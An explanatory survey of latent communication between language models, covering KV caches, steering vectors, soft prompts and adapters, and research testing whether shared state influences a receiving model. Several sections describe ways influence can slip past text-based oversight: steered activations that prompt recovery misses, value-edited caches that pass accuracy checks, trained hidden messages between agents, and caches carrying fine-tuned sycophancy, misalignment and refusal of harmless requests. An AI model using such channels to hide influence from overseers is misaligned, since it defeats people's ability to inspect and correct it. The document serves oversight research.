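# Shared internal state between language models: how it carries influence and how it can be monitored

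## What models can share besides text

Language models often work in groups. One model plans a task and another carries it out, or several models each handle part of a question and combine their answers. They normally exchange text, which one model writes and another takes as input. But a model computes many numbers to produce each word, and software can pass those numbers directly to another model. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) calls this latent communication and surveys eighteen methods for it. The main advantage of latent communication is speed, since the first model does not have to write everything out and the second does not have to process it all again. The main drawback is that people cannot read what the models exchange.

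The sender is the model that produces a shared state, the receiver is the model that computes with it, and the carrier is the shared object. The five carriers discussed here are soft prompts, activations, KV caches, prefix caches and weights. They differ mainly in where they enter the receiver's computation, which is easiest to see by following one token through a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models.

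### The path of a token

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 151,936 entries in its vocabulary, according to its published configuration file. Each token's number then selects a vector from a table. This vector, called the token's embedding, has 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B.

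The vector passes through a series of layers, 36 of them in Qwen3-8B. Each layer computes two updates from the vector and adds them to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other comes from a small feed-forward network, which handles each token separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from those probabilities. An activation is any vector computed along the way, at one layer and one token position. The activations that researchers move between models mostly come from the residual stream.

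Attention is the only place where tokens affect each other. For each token, the layer multiplies the residual vector (after rescaling it) by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the standard formula for what the current token receives:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $q$ is the current token's query, and $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values of that token and all the tokens before it. The product $qK^\top$ gives one score per token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the values, so each token's key determines how much its value contributes. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.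 Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads per layer, which share 8 sets of keys and values.

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values stay the same when later tokens are added. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) derives this property formally. The KV cache stores the keys and values for every token at every layer so the model can reuse them. With the cache, the model works in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache. In decode, it generates one token at a time, attending to the cache and adding an entry for each new token.

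### Where each carrier enters

A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors that software places in front of the input embeddings. Training adjusts these vectors, but not the model's weights, until the model does some task well. Prefix tuning, a deeper variant, adds trained vectors at every layer. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) describes them as trained keys and values, so a prefix has the same form as a KV cache even though no token produced it.

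Software inserts an activation at one layer by overwriting the residual vector there or adding to it. A steering vector is a direction added this way to push the model's behaviour toward, say, a more formal style. The layers below the insertion have already run, but the layers above compute their keys and values from the changed vector, so the change also enters the cache, where later tokens attend to it.

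A shared KV cache enters the receiver at every attention layer. The receiver skips prefill for the shared tokens and attends to the keys and values the sender computed. The shared cache can replace the receiver's own cache for those tokens (replacement) or be used alongside it (augmentation).

A prefix cache is a KV cache plus a rule for when to reuse it. If thousands of requests begin with the same instructions, the serving software can run prefill on those instructions once, store the result, and load it whenever a new request begins with the same tokens. Because the software applies this rule automatically, one user's request can supply state to another user's request without either of them arranging it.

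Shared weights change a model's computation instead of supplying an input to it. Most start from a base model, the common model before anyone adapts it. A fine-tune is a copy of the base model trained further on a narrower set of examples. Changing every weight takes a lot of compute and memory, so many developers train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. It keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W + BA$. The query matrix in one layer of Qwen3-8B is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-32 adapter for that matrix has 262,144, one sixty-fourth as many. Software can switch the adapter on or off. Merging combines several fine-tunes into one model. The usual method subtracts the base weights from each fine-tune to get a task vector, then adds scaled copies of the task vectors to the base.

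### How long each carrier acts

An activation inserted once affects the current answer and any later turns that reuse the cache it altered. A steering vector affects the model for as long as the software keeps adding it. A KV cache usually lasts for one answer or one conversation. A soft prompt is a small file that can affect a single request or every request for months, depending on which requests the operator attaches it to.

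*Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between keeping prefix caches in a local store, which belongs to one running copy of the model, and in a shared store, which many copies can use. The shared store outlives the copies, so state from one session can appear in another after a restart, or even after an update to the model.

Adapters and merged weights are both weights, but they apply to requests differently. Multi-adapter servers can choose a different LoRA adapter for each request, while merged weights act on every token of every request until the operator deploys another model. With merged weights, no request contains a separate object that an overseer could inspect or remove.

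### The size of a cache

The memory a cache needs per token is simple to work out. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, give it as

$$2 \times L \times n_{\mathrm{kv}} \times d_{\mathrm{head}} \times b$$

where the 2 counts keys and values, $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{\mathrm{kv}}$ the number of key-value heads, $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ the length of each key, and $b$ the bytes per number. The configuration of Qwen3-8B lists 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and a two-byte number format. That gives 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or about 147 kB for each token.

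A token of English text is about four characters, or roughly 4 bytes, so the cache is about 37,000 times larger than the text it encodes. A prompt of 1,000 tokens is 4 kB of text and 147 MB of cache, and a prompt that fills the model's 40,960-token context takes about 6 GB of cache. A single residual vector is 8,192 bytes. The cache figures hold only for standard attention. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) tested three models, including Qwen3.5-4B, which uses linear attention in 24 of its 32 layers. Those layers keep a state of fixed size however long the text gets.

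A cache that a model computed from a text is a fixed function of that text and the model's weights, so for a receiver with the same weights, its 147 kB per token hold no information beyond the text. Qasim and colleagues showed this by generating 30 tokens with the cache and then without it, recomputing everything each time. The output was the same, token for token, in all six models they tried. The ratio therefore does not measure how much more information a cache conveys. Liu compares the 15 to 17 bits that one token can convey with a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits in a single hidden state, but capacity is only an upper limit. The extra capacity matters because it leaves room for states that did not come from text.

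### State that text can rebuild

A shared state is recomputable if the receiver could rebuild it exactly from text that an overseer can read. The clearest case is an exact prefix cache returned to the model that made it. *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) tested this by giving models background passages for 700 questions, once as text in the prompt and once as a precomputed cache. Qwen3-8B answered 500 of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B answered the other 200. For every question, the outputs were identical under both methods. With a cache like this, an overseer who reads the text has seen everything the cache supplies, but still has to predict what the model will do with it, as with any prompt.

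A cache can differ from the one the full prompt would have produced even when the visible words are the same. Chat models use special marker tokens around each message, and when Pustovit built caches from the same passages without the markers, accuracy fell by 6 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 5.5 on Llama. Joining two separately built caches also lowered accuracy by 6 points, because both had been numbered from position zero. The model has to match as well. Song and colleagues list the adapter, the precision of the weights, the version of the weights and the storage format of the cache as things that can change the stored state while the tokens stay the same. An overseer therefore needs a record of where a cache came from, its provenance, as well as the text.

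Text can also be recovered from internal state. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely give different internal states, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states at one layer. It tries candidate tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed state, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. The proof assumes real numbers of unlimited precision. When each number is stored in two bytes, however, a vector of 4,096 numbers has fewer possible values than there are Qwen3-8B prompts of about 3,800 tokens, so some long prompts must have the same state at their last token. This hardly affects the algorithm, because it uses the states at every position.

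Text can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible states of a whole cache. Choosing one token from Qwen3-8B's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, while the cache entry for that token has almost 1.2 million. Most of the states that text can't produce would presumably yield gibberish, but some are useful, and people already create them on purpose.

Soft prompts are one example. Training can move their vectors anywhere, so the vectors need not match the embedding of any real token. An overseer can look up the token nearest to each vector, but *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), which trains soft prompts to disturb a model's reasoning about syllogisms, calls this lookup "at best a rough diagnostic" and does not try to translate the vectors into a sentence.

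Models can also share edited key-value caches. Pustovit took pairs of careful and careless code samples, computed a cache for each, and added the difference between their values to a fresh cache. The keys had to stay unchanged because the model rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position, and adding keys from different positions ruined the output. Editing only the values raised Qwen3-8B's score for defensive coding from 0.60 to 1.93 on a nine-point scale. A weaker edit toward formal writing, made to a cache that also carried facts, raised measured formality by a fifth, while accuracy was 73.0%, against 72.5% without the edit. Someone who checked that cache by reading its source text and grading the answers for accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

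Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, give the general argument for activations. Only finitely many prompts fit within a given maximum length, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector almost surely moves the model off all of them. They also ran the prompt-recovery algorithm on steered activations in three models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer. It failed at the first token for every prompt. When they forced it to take the nearest token each time, it mostly returned the original prompt, and running that prompt gave unsteered behaviour. Someone monitoring activations by translating them back into text could therefore miss the steering, because the translation looks normal but leaves it out.

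The proof covers only exact equality of states. It does not account for rounding, though a test on a model with four-bit weights gave the same result, and it leaves open how close a prompt could get. It also does not show that text cannot produce the same behaviour. In Pustovit's coding test, putting the code samples in the prompt scored 3.67, about twice as high as the edited cache. But if no prompt can produce a state, its influence cannot be found by reading the text that came with it.

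A foreign cache, one that a different model computed, is a less obvious case because it does come from text. Loos and Eberle ran a prompt through a LoRA fine-tune and let the base model generate from the resulting cache, and some of the fine-tune's behaviour carried over. An overseer could read the whole prompt and miss what the adapter had changed. The cache is not recomputable, because the base model would produce a different one from the same prompt. Someone who has the sender's weights can still check it by running the sender on that prompt and comparing the results. A match confirms where the cache came from but is little help in predicting what the receiver will do with it. A soft prompt can't be checked this way because there is no text to run, so the overseer can only compare the vectors with a trusted copy or test the receiver's behaviour.

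## How to tell whether shared state influences the receiver

A shared state can hold a lot of information that the receiver never uses. Developers of latent communication systems usually support their methods by showing that accuracy rises when models share state, but almost any cache might raise accuracy, even one about an unrelated question, if it gets the receiver to answer in the right format. In July and August 2026, two groups of researchers tested this by replacing the shared state in existing systems and measuring how the receiver's answers changed.

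Both groups studied LatentMAS, a system that Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. It runs several copies of one model in turn, for example as planner, critic, refiner and solver. All but the last reason without writing text. At each step, the software takes the vector from the copy's last layer, multiplies it by a fixed matrix so that it resembles a token embedding, and feeds it back in as the next input. Accuracy was usually highest with 40 to 80 of these steps. When a copy finishes, the software places its entire KV cache in front of the next copy's, layer by layer. The last copy writes the answer.

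Zou and colleagues found this method 2.8% more accurate on average than the same sequence of copies exchanging text, and about four times as fast. They also proved that a receiver with the sender's cache gives the same output as one that processes the sender's outputs directly. The proof shows that the transfer loses nothing, but not that the receiver uses what it gets.

### Four claims and their tests

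*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) uses "message" for any state the sender passes on. Its comparisons separate four claims about a message that a single accuracy score does not distinguish.

One claim is that the message encodes information. To test it, a researcher tries to predict some fact about the sender from the message and compares the result with the result on shuffled data. Zhang and Emu tried to predict whether the sender's own answer was correct. Some version of this claim is almost always true of a cache computed from text, since Nikolaou and colleagues could recover whole prompts from hidden states. But the test doesn't involve the receiver, so a message can pass it even if the receiver ignores the message.

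Another claim is that the presence of a message changes the receiver. Researchers can test this by running the receiver on the same question with and without the message. A difference between the two runs shows that the receiver responds to the message, but a block of meaningless numbers might also produce a difference.

A stronger claim is that the message's specific content changes the receiver. Researchers test this with a mismatched-message control, in which the receiver gets a message that the same sender made from a different example. This message has the same form and about the same length as the right one, so if the receiver does worse with it, the cause is the content.

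The last claim is that a separate sender adds something the receiver could not produce alone. To test this, the researcher has the receiver make its own message about the same example, using the same amount of computation, and compares the answers it gives after its own message with those it gives after the sender's.

### Opposite effects in one accuracy score

The mismatched-message control splits the effect of a channel on accuracy into two parts:

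$$A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{mismatched}} - A_{\text{none}}) + (A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{mismatched}})$$

Each $A$ is the receiver's accuracy under one condition. The first bracket is the effect of getting a message about some other problem, and the second is the extra effect of getting one about the right problem.

Zhang and Emu applied this to LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the channel lowered the 4B model's accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point, because two substantial effects nearly cancelled. Messages about other problems lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and using the right messages instead raised it by 5.17 points (−6.17 + 5.17 = −1.00). The table gives the same split, in percentage points, for all their tests. MATH-500 consists of competition maths problems and ARC-Challenge of school science questions.

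| Benchmark | Model | Total effect | Effect of a mismatched message | Extra effect of the right message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

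On MATH-500, the channel raised the 4B model's accuracy by 15 points, but messages about the wrong problem produced more than half of that gain. They produced about four fifths of the 8B model's gain.

The samples are small. The GSM8K figures for the 4B model come from 100 problems with three runs each, and both parts of the split differ significantly from zero. The MATH-500 figures come from single runs on 60 problems for the 4B model and 40 for the 8B model. The 95% confidence interval for the 4B model's 6.67 points runs from 0.42 to 12.50, and the interval for the 8B model's 1.88 points includes zero.

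The test for a separate sender again gave different results. On GSM8K, the 4B receiver scored 2 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, a difference that chance could explain. On MATH-500, the 8B receiver scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own, though with 40 problems that is only four answers. The sender's message also beat no message by 10 points, so the receiver's own message must not have helped. The sender's messages about other problems raised the score by about 8 points, and the right content added only 1.88 more. The sender did help, but mostly not by supplying information about the problem.

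Zhang and Emu also measured how much a message changed the receiver's probabilities for the first token of its answer. Some 4B runs showed large changes in these probabilities but no gain in accuracy. On MATH-500, accuracy rose even in runs where the probabilities barely changed. Checking only one of these measures would miss some of the influence.

### When the receiver needs the sender's facts

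If swapping the message makes no difference on an ordinary benchmark, the receiver may be unable to use the message, or it may not need it. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) introduces a task to distinguish these two cases. The sender sees a registry of four made-up names, each paired with a made-up signal word. The receiver sees only a question that gives one signal word and asks which of the four names goes with it. The software generates new names and words for every example, so without the cache the receiver can only guess, with a one-in-four chance of being right.

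With LatentMAS on Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender instead saw a registry that lacked the information needed to answer the question, the receiver scored 23 to 25%. The gap was about as large for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's phi-4. It was smaller for Mistral-Nemo-12B, which scored 84 to 86% with the right cache. Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the registry as a paragraph of ordinary sentences, and Qwen3-8B again answered every question correctly.

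When the receiver was given a cache from another example, its accuracy on the registry task fell to 11%, well below guessing. About 64% of its answers were the correct letter for that other example, compared with 21 to 23% when the sender had seen an irrelevant registry. So the receiver used the cache's content even when it was wrong, which is the most direct evidence in either audit that a cache can determine a model's answer.

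The receiver's dependence on the cache varied by setting. When Cheng and colleagues also wrote the correct registry into the receiver's prompt, it scored 100% even with a mismatched cache.

The receiver probably got the facts from the cached prompt rather than from LatentMAS's wordless reasoning steps. When the software discarded the prompt's part of the cache and kept only the latest reasoning steps, accuracy fell to about 3.5%, whether the receiver was given the right cache or a mismatched one. But only about a fifth of those outputs contained an answer the scoring program could read, so the change may have disrupted the receiver in other ways.

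Cheng and colleagues tested two other systems on the registry task. The first, from *KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025), sends only the highest-ranked layers of the cache. It ranks each layer by how strongly the question's tokens attend to the sender's context in that layer, with a bonus for layers near a chosen depth. The sender and receiver must be copies or fine-tunes of one base model so that their layers correspond. The second, C2C (Cache-to-Cache), uses a trained network to translate one model's cache for a different model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3-8B as the receiver, averaged over three runs.

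| Cache the receiver gets | LatentMAS | KVComm | C2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the right registry | 100.0 | 31.6 | 23.0 |
| From another example | 11.1 | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| From an irrelevant registry | 24.3 | 23.8 | 21.3 |
| All zeros | 1.8 | 24.3 | 6.0 |

With KVComm, the receiver scored 9 points higher with the right cache than with a mismatched one, and it scored higher in every run, so some of the facts got through. The number of layers sent may explain why so few did. Cheng and colleagues sent 11 of 36 layers, following KVComm's 30% setting. Shi and colleagues had tested several settings with two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answer, the receiver scored 0.13 without any cache, 0.02 with 30% of the layers, 0.28 with 50%, and 0.41 with 70%.

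C2C's translated caches changed the receiver's accuracy without passing it the facts. Accuracy was about 23% with any real cache and 6% with a cache of zeros, but the choice of registry behind the real cache made no measurable difference. Cheng and colleagues tested only one released version of C2C, which translates from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B, so other versions might behave differently.

### When the receiver can answer alone

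On standard benchmarks, the receiver sees the whole question and the sender has no private facts. Cheng and colleagues ran LatentMAS on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with five runs of 500 questions each. They used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out differences larger than a preset limit, because failing to find a difference does not prove that any difference is small. They set the limit at 2.8 points, based on the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues reported.

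In all seven tests with Qwen3 models, the difference between right and mismatched caches stayed within that limit. Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% on GSM8K with either cache. Only 7 of the 500 mismatched caches came from a problem with the same answer, so coincidental matches do not explain the result. Two tests with Mistral-Nemo-12B also showed no benefit from the right cache, but they were not precise enough to meet the standard for equivalence.

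The receiver was still responding to the cache in these tests. When Cheng and colleagues filled the cache with random numbers of the same average size and spread, accuracy fell below 2% in every case.

Only Qwen3-4B on GSM8K showed a clear benefit from the right cache. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, the model scored 92.36% with no cache, 89.24% with a mismatched one and 90.76% with the right one. The mismatched cache lowered the score by 3.12 points, and the right content recovered 1.52 of them, leaving a net loss of 1.60. Zhang and Emu's audit found the same pattern with larger numbers, so a LatentMAS cache probably does hurt this model on these problems, with the right content making up part of the loss. Cheng and colleagues did not reproduce Zhang and Emu's result for the 8B model, where the right content seemed to hurt, so that result may have been noise.

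On MedQA, the cache mattered a lot and its specific content hardly at all. Replacing it with zeros cost Qwen3-8B 14.7 points, while replacing it with a cache from another question cost 0.4. An extra test with no cache shows where the 14.7 points come from:

- The receiver scored 60.5% with zeros and 64.2% with no cache, so the zeros themselves did 3.7 points of damage.
- It scored 74.8% with a cache from another medical question, 10.6 points more than with none.
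- The right cache added the last 0.4 points, for 75.2%.

Part of the middle step is formatting. Without a cache, 554 of 2,500 outputs had no answer that the scoring program could read, compared with 34 with the right cache. Those counts imply that, among readable answers, the receiver was correct about 82% of the time without the cache and 76% with it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the questions that led to unreadable answers may have been harder. Still, the cache may have helped mainly by getting the receiver to state an answer, with little effect on its medical reasoning.

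In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in C2C and LatentMAS. The systems beat the receiver alone by up to 15.44 points, but swapping in messages from other questions changed accuracy by at most 0.60 points. When they averaged the output of C2C's translation network over five wrong messages, the receiver kept 93 to 96% of its accuracy. Training such a network can in itself improve the receiver, much as fine-tuning would, in which case a better sender makes little difference. When they replaced C2C's sender with larger models whose own accuracy was up to 30 points higher, the receiver gained only 3.5 points.

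They then changed what the sender shares. C2C shares the sender's cache of a question the receiver has already seen, whereas Draft-KV shares the cache from an answer the sender has drafted. On MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 37.45% alone, 78.04% with drafts from Qwen3-8B and 36.40% with drafts for other questions. When Wu and colleagues used the same design with a smaller sender and sent only the question's cache, the receiver scored less than 0.2 points higher with the right cache than with a wrong one. The null results for question caches therefore do not extend to caches that contain an answer.

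### Changing one fact

A mismatched message differs from the right one in every detail, so a more precise test changes one fact and checks whether the answer changes to match. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, October 2026) reports such a test. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill it in over many steps, revising as they go, instead of writing from left to right. The sender compressed its internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers each, about one kilobyte in total. A trained adapter passed them to the receiver, and both models' weights stayed fixed.

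The small model Tiny-A2D solved lookup puzzles whose facts the researchers had split between two agents. It scored 8.6% without a message, 72.9% with the right one and 9.3% with a mismatched one. When they changed one of the sender's facts, the receiver's answer followed from the new fact 72.9% of the time, the same as its score with the original facts. With the larger Dream-7B, the researchers told one agent which of ten codes to look up and gave the other the list. When they changed the list, the receiver gave the altered code every time.

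They also split the supporting facts for questions from QASC, a set of science questions, between two Dream-7B agents. The receiver scored 72.6% without a message, 80.8% with the right one, and 46.8% with a mismatched one. The mismatched message lowered the score about three times as much as the right one raised it. Wu and colleagues saw something similar with Draft-KV. Mismatched messages lowered the receiver's score by 1.4 points on average when both models saw the same question, and by 11.0 when each held different evidence.

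Timing mattered too. On QASC, a single exchange just before the answer scored 87.8%, higher than four exchanges along the way. In the code task, a single late exchange scored only 10.8%, because the agent with the list needed the request before it could choose a code.

Gazzaev and colleagues created these channels by training an adapter for each task. Their first attempts to reuse adapters on other tasks gave no detectable benefit. The experiments show that a very small message can control an answer when an adapter has been trained for that purpose, but they are not evidence that models would develop such messages without that training.

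### What follows for oversight

A channel can change a receiver's output without giving it useful information. On ARC-Challenge, LatentMAS lowered Qwen3-4B's score by more than 7 points whether the cache came from the right question or a wrong one. Cheng and colleagues also tested a crude channel that gave a Qwen3-4B model 16 vectors while it checked another model's answers to 200 questions. Without the vectors, the checker fixed one more answer than it spoiled. With vectors made from the right example, it spoiled 36 more than it fixed, and with vectors from other examples or random tokens, it spoiled 46 more than it fixed. Much of the loss came from outputs with no readable decision. An overseer decoding the random vectors would find no message, even though they did at least as much damage as the vectors from the right example.

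A channel that has no effect on a benchmark can still mislead the receiver on other tasks. The content of the LatentMAS channel made no difference to Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, but on the registry task the same channel led the model to another example's answer 64% of the time. The receiver could solve the maths problems alone, but it could get the registry facts only from the channel. Developers often give agents different documents or tools, which makes the receiver depend on the sender in the same way. A safety test should therefore include tasks where the sender holds information the receiver lacks, and should check what happens when that information is wrong.

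The 2.8-point limit is also a poor threshold for safety. Cheng and colleagues chose it to test a claimed gain in accuracy, and it would allow a net change of 28 correct answers per thousand. Even more answers could change, because a message that corrects some answers and spoils as many others leaves accuracy unchanged.

Mismatched messages also cannot reveal an influence that is the same in every message. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned the sender to flatter users, and every cache it produces makes the receiver a little more flattering. The right cache and the mismatched one would have the same effect. To find this kind of influence, a researcher has to keep the text fixed and change the sender, for instance by running one prompt through both the base model and the fine-tune. The researcher also has to measure directly how flattering the receiver is, since the receiver's accuracy might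 not change.

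## Which trained behaviours travel in a KV cache

In October 2026, Loos and Eberle fine-tuned models to behave in new ways, ran the same prompts through each fine-tune and its base model, and let each model generate from the other's cache, a method they call KV-cache patching. A base model and its LoRA fine-tune have the same architecture, tokenizer and chat template, so each can use the other's cache without translation, and any change in the answers comes from what fine-tuning did to the keys and values.

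### Patching in both directions

The experiment covered three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) and 12 behaviours, each with its own adapter. Four were conventions about the form of an answer: always writing in German, never using capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asks only for the final number. Four were dispositions. One was endorsing false claims about geography, a form of sycophancy. The other three came from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. Narrow training of this kind can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The last four were capabilities: extracting JSON records from text, parsing requests into formal trees, and converting Georgian and Hungarian spelling into pronunciation.

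Loos and Eberle also varied how much of the cache came from the sender. At the lowest level, the sender processed the whole prompt except its last token, and the receiver processed that token and generated the answer. Ordinary cache reuse works like this, because the receiver has to process at least one token itself to make a prediction. At the middle level, the sender also supplied the entry for the last prompt token. At the highest level, it supplied the entries for the answer too. The receiver chose each token, and the sender then processed that token and overwrote the receiver's keys and values, so the sender had to keep running until the answer was finished.

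Conventions travelled well from the fine-tune's cache to the base model. The weakest, lower-case writing on Qwen2.5, levelled off at about 48%. Dispositions also travelled substantially, but usually only when the fine-tune also supplied the last prompt token or the answer tokens. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the base model on its own never did. With the fine-tune's cache at the highest level of coverage, the base model gave them 4.8% of the time. Capabilities mostly did not travel, although some of the pronunciation skill did. Each reported rate is based on 860 to 3,000 answers.

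In the other direction, the fine-tunes mostly lost their conventions and dispositions when they generated from the base model's cache, even though the adapter was still on. They kept more of their capabilities. JSON extraction and parsing got worse at the highest level, but 17 to 41% of the parsing answers there ended in endless repetition, so part of that drop came from broken output.

The two directions test different things. Patching the fine-tune's cache into the base model shows whether the cache is sufficient to produce a behaviour. Patching the base model's cache into the fine-tune shows whether the fine-tune relies on its own cache for it. Loos and Eberle sorted the behaviours by both results:

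| | Fine-tune relies on its cache | Fine-tune does not rely on its cache |
|---|---|---|
| Cache is sufficient | German, refusal, lower case, misalignment, sycophancy, step-by-step reasoning (Qwen models) | Step-by-step reasoning (Llama) |
| Cache is not sufficient | Misalignment (Qwen models, lowest level of coverage) | JSON extraction, parsing, pronunciation |

Misalignment appears twice because it depended on how many of the tokens the fine-tuned model had processed. On the Qwen models, handing over the prompt's cache once, as ordinary reuse does, did not make the base model misaligned. The 4.8% figure comes from a setup in which the fine-tuned model processed every token of the answer.

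Loos and Eberle suggest that a LoRA adapter may act like steering that the model has learned to write into its own prompt representations. The base model can already write German and refuse requests, so a changed cache only has to activate those behaviours. The base model can't produce the parsing format, and an ordinary fine-tune's cache doesn't supply that skill. This result may not hold for caches optimised for a skill, since Loos and Eberle point out that prefixes trained specifically for reasoning, like those in *ReasonCACHE*, match the accuracy of fine-tuning.

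### The tokens that carry the behaviour

To find where in the prompt the effect arises, Loos and Eberle extended the patched part of the cache one token at a time. At each step they gave the receiver a fixed answer and compared its next-token probabilities with those of the two original models, using the score

$$s = \frac{D_B}{D_F + D_B}$$

where $D_B$ and $D_F$ are the average divergences from the base model and from the fine-tune. A score of 0 means the receiver predicts exactly as the base model does, and 1 means it predicts exactly as the fine-tune does.

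On Qwen2.5, the scores for several behaviours jumped inside the default system prompt, at the chat template's marker tokens and at the model's name. The user's words usually added little. The scores jumped again at the markers between the user's message and the answer, moderately for most conventions and by a large amount for dispositions. These tokens are the same in every training example, so fine-tuning can store a behaviour at positions that every later prompt will also contain.

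Qwen3.5 has no default system prompt, and almost all of the change happened in the last nine tokens of its template. When the fine-tune's cache stopped at the end of the user's message, the score for conventions and dispositions had reached only 0.02 to 0.17. For this model, a shared cache could carry most of the fine-tune's behaviour if it includes those nine tokens, but would probably carry little if it ends before them. The score covers only predictions along a fixed answer, so a model that writes freely may behave differently.

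### How the strength of training changes the result

The main experiments used a low learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Loos and Eberle varied this rate for the German-speaking Qwen2.5. At their default of $10^{-5}$, the fine-tune stopped answering in German when it had the base model's cache. It still answered in German 64% of the time at $10^{-4}$ and 86% at $2 \times 10^{-4}$, so stronger training had put the behaviour into the weights that act during decode. The fine-tune's cache also carried the behaviour at every learning rate, with the base model answering in German 78 to 97% of the time when it had that cache.

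Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, behaved like LoRA trained at about eight times the learning rate. At the highest learning rate tested, the fully fine-tuned models answered in German at least 97% of the time on their own, but the base model answered in German only 21% of the time when given their caches. In another test, on Qwen2.5 and Llama at a lower learning rate, the fully fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 5 to 8% of the time, and the base model did so at most 1% of the time when given their prompt caches.

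These results come from models of 4 to 8 billion parameters trained on narrow tasks. Developers usually train released chat models on a much wider range of examples, so the split between cache and weights may differ in such models.

### Caches from an earlier or later version

When a company updates a model without changing its architecture, it could save computation by reusing the old version's caches. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026) tested this on larger models, using four pairs that were mainly versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The sender processed a long shared prefix, and the receiver processed the question and wrote the answer.

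One prefix held a list of records and an instruction to return only the value that matched a given key. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the version without instruction training, processed the prefix itself, it usually restated the question and scored 0%. When it received the instruction-trained version's cache of the same prefix, it scored 91% on prefixes of about 2,000 tokens. The records were available either way, so the instruction-trained version's processing of the instruction probably made the difference. This result fits Loos and Eberle's finding that conventions travel, and it comes from a model about 35 times larger than their largest.

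A sender's habits do not always carry over. Qwen3-30B-A3B tends to start with thinking-style text, so it scored 0% on a test that allowed only eight tokens. Its successor, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, generated from the same cache and scored 80% on the shortest prefixes, compared with 87.5% on its own cache. The successor's habit of answering directly was presumably in its weights. The successor also processed the question itself, and Loos and Eberle found some of the largest effects at the end of the prompt.

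Many answers can change even when the average score barely moves. On prefixes of 32,000 tokens, the July update to DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 49 of 192 questions right with its own cache and 60 with its predecessor's. Using the old cache corrected 24 answers and made 13 right ones wrong. On a set of questions about long documents, the two caches led to the same first token 87.5% of the time and almost the same average score, but 46% of the answers diverged later on. Some only gained a few words because the model did not stop where it otherwise would have, while others changed in substance. On a question from another benchmark about where someone's father had died, the model answered Washington with its own cache. With the old cache, it answered St. Louis, which the text connected with the son.

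In *DroidSpeak*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found larger losses. They tested eight pairs of models with a common base, on tasks where the receiver was better than the sender. When the receiver used the sender's whole cache, most pairs lost more than half their accuracy on HotpotQA. The researchers then replaced one layer's cache at a time and found that only about 11% of layers were sensitive to the change. Their system recomputes those layers and reuses the sender's cache for the rest, which makes prefill about three times faster with little loss in task scores.

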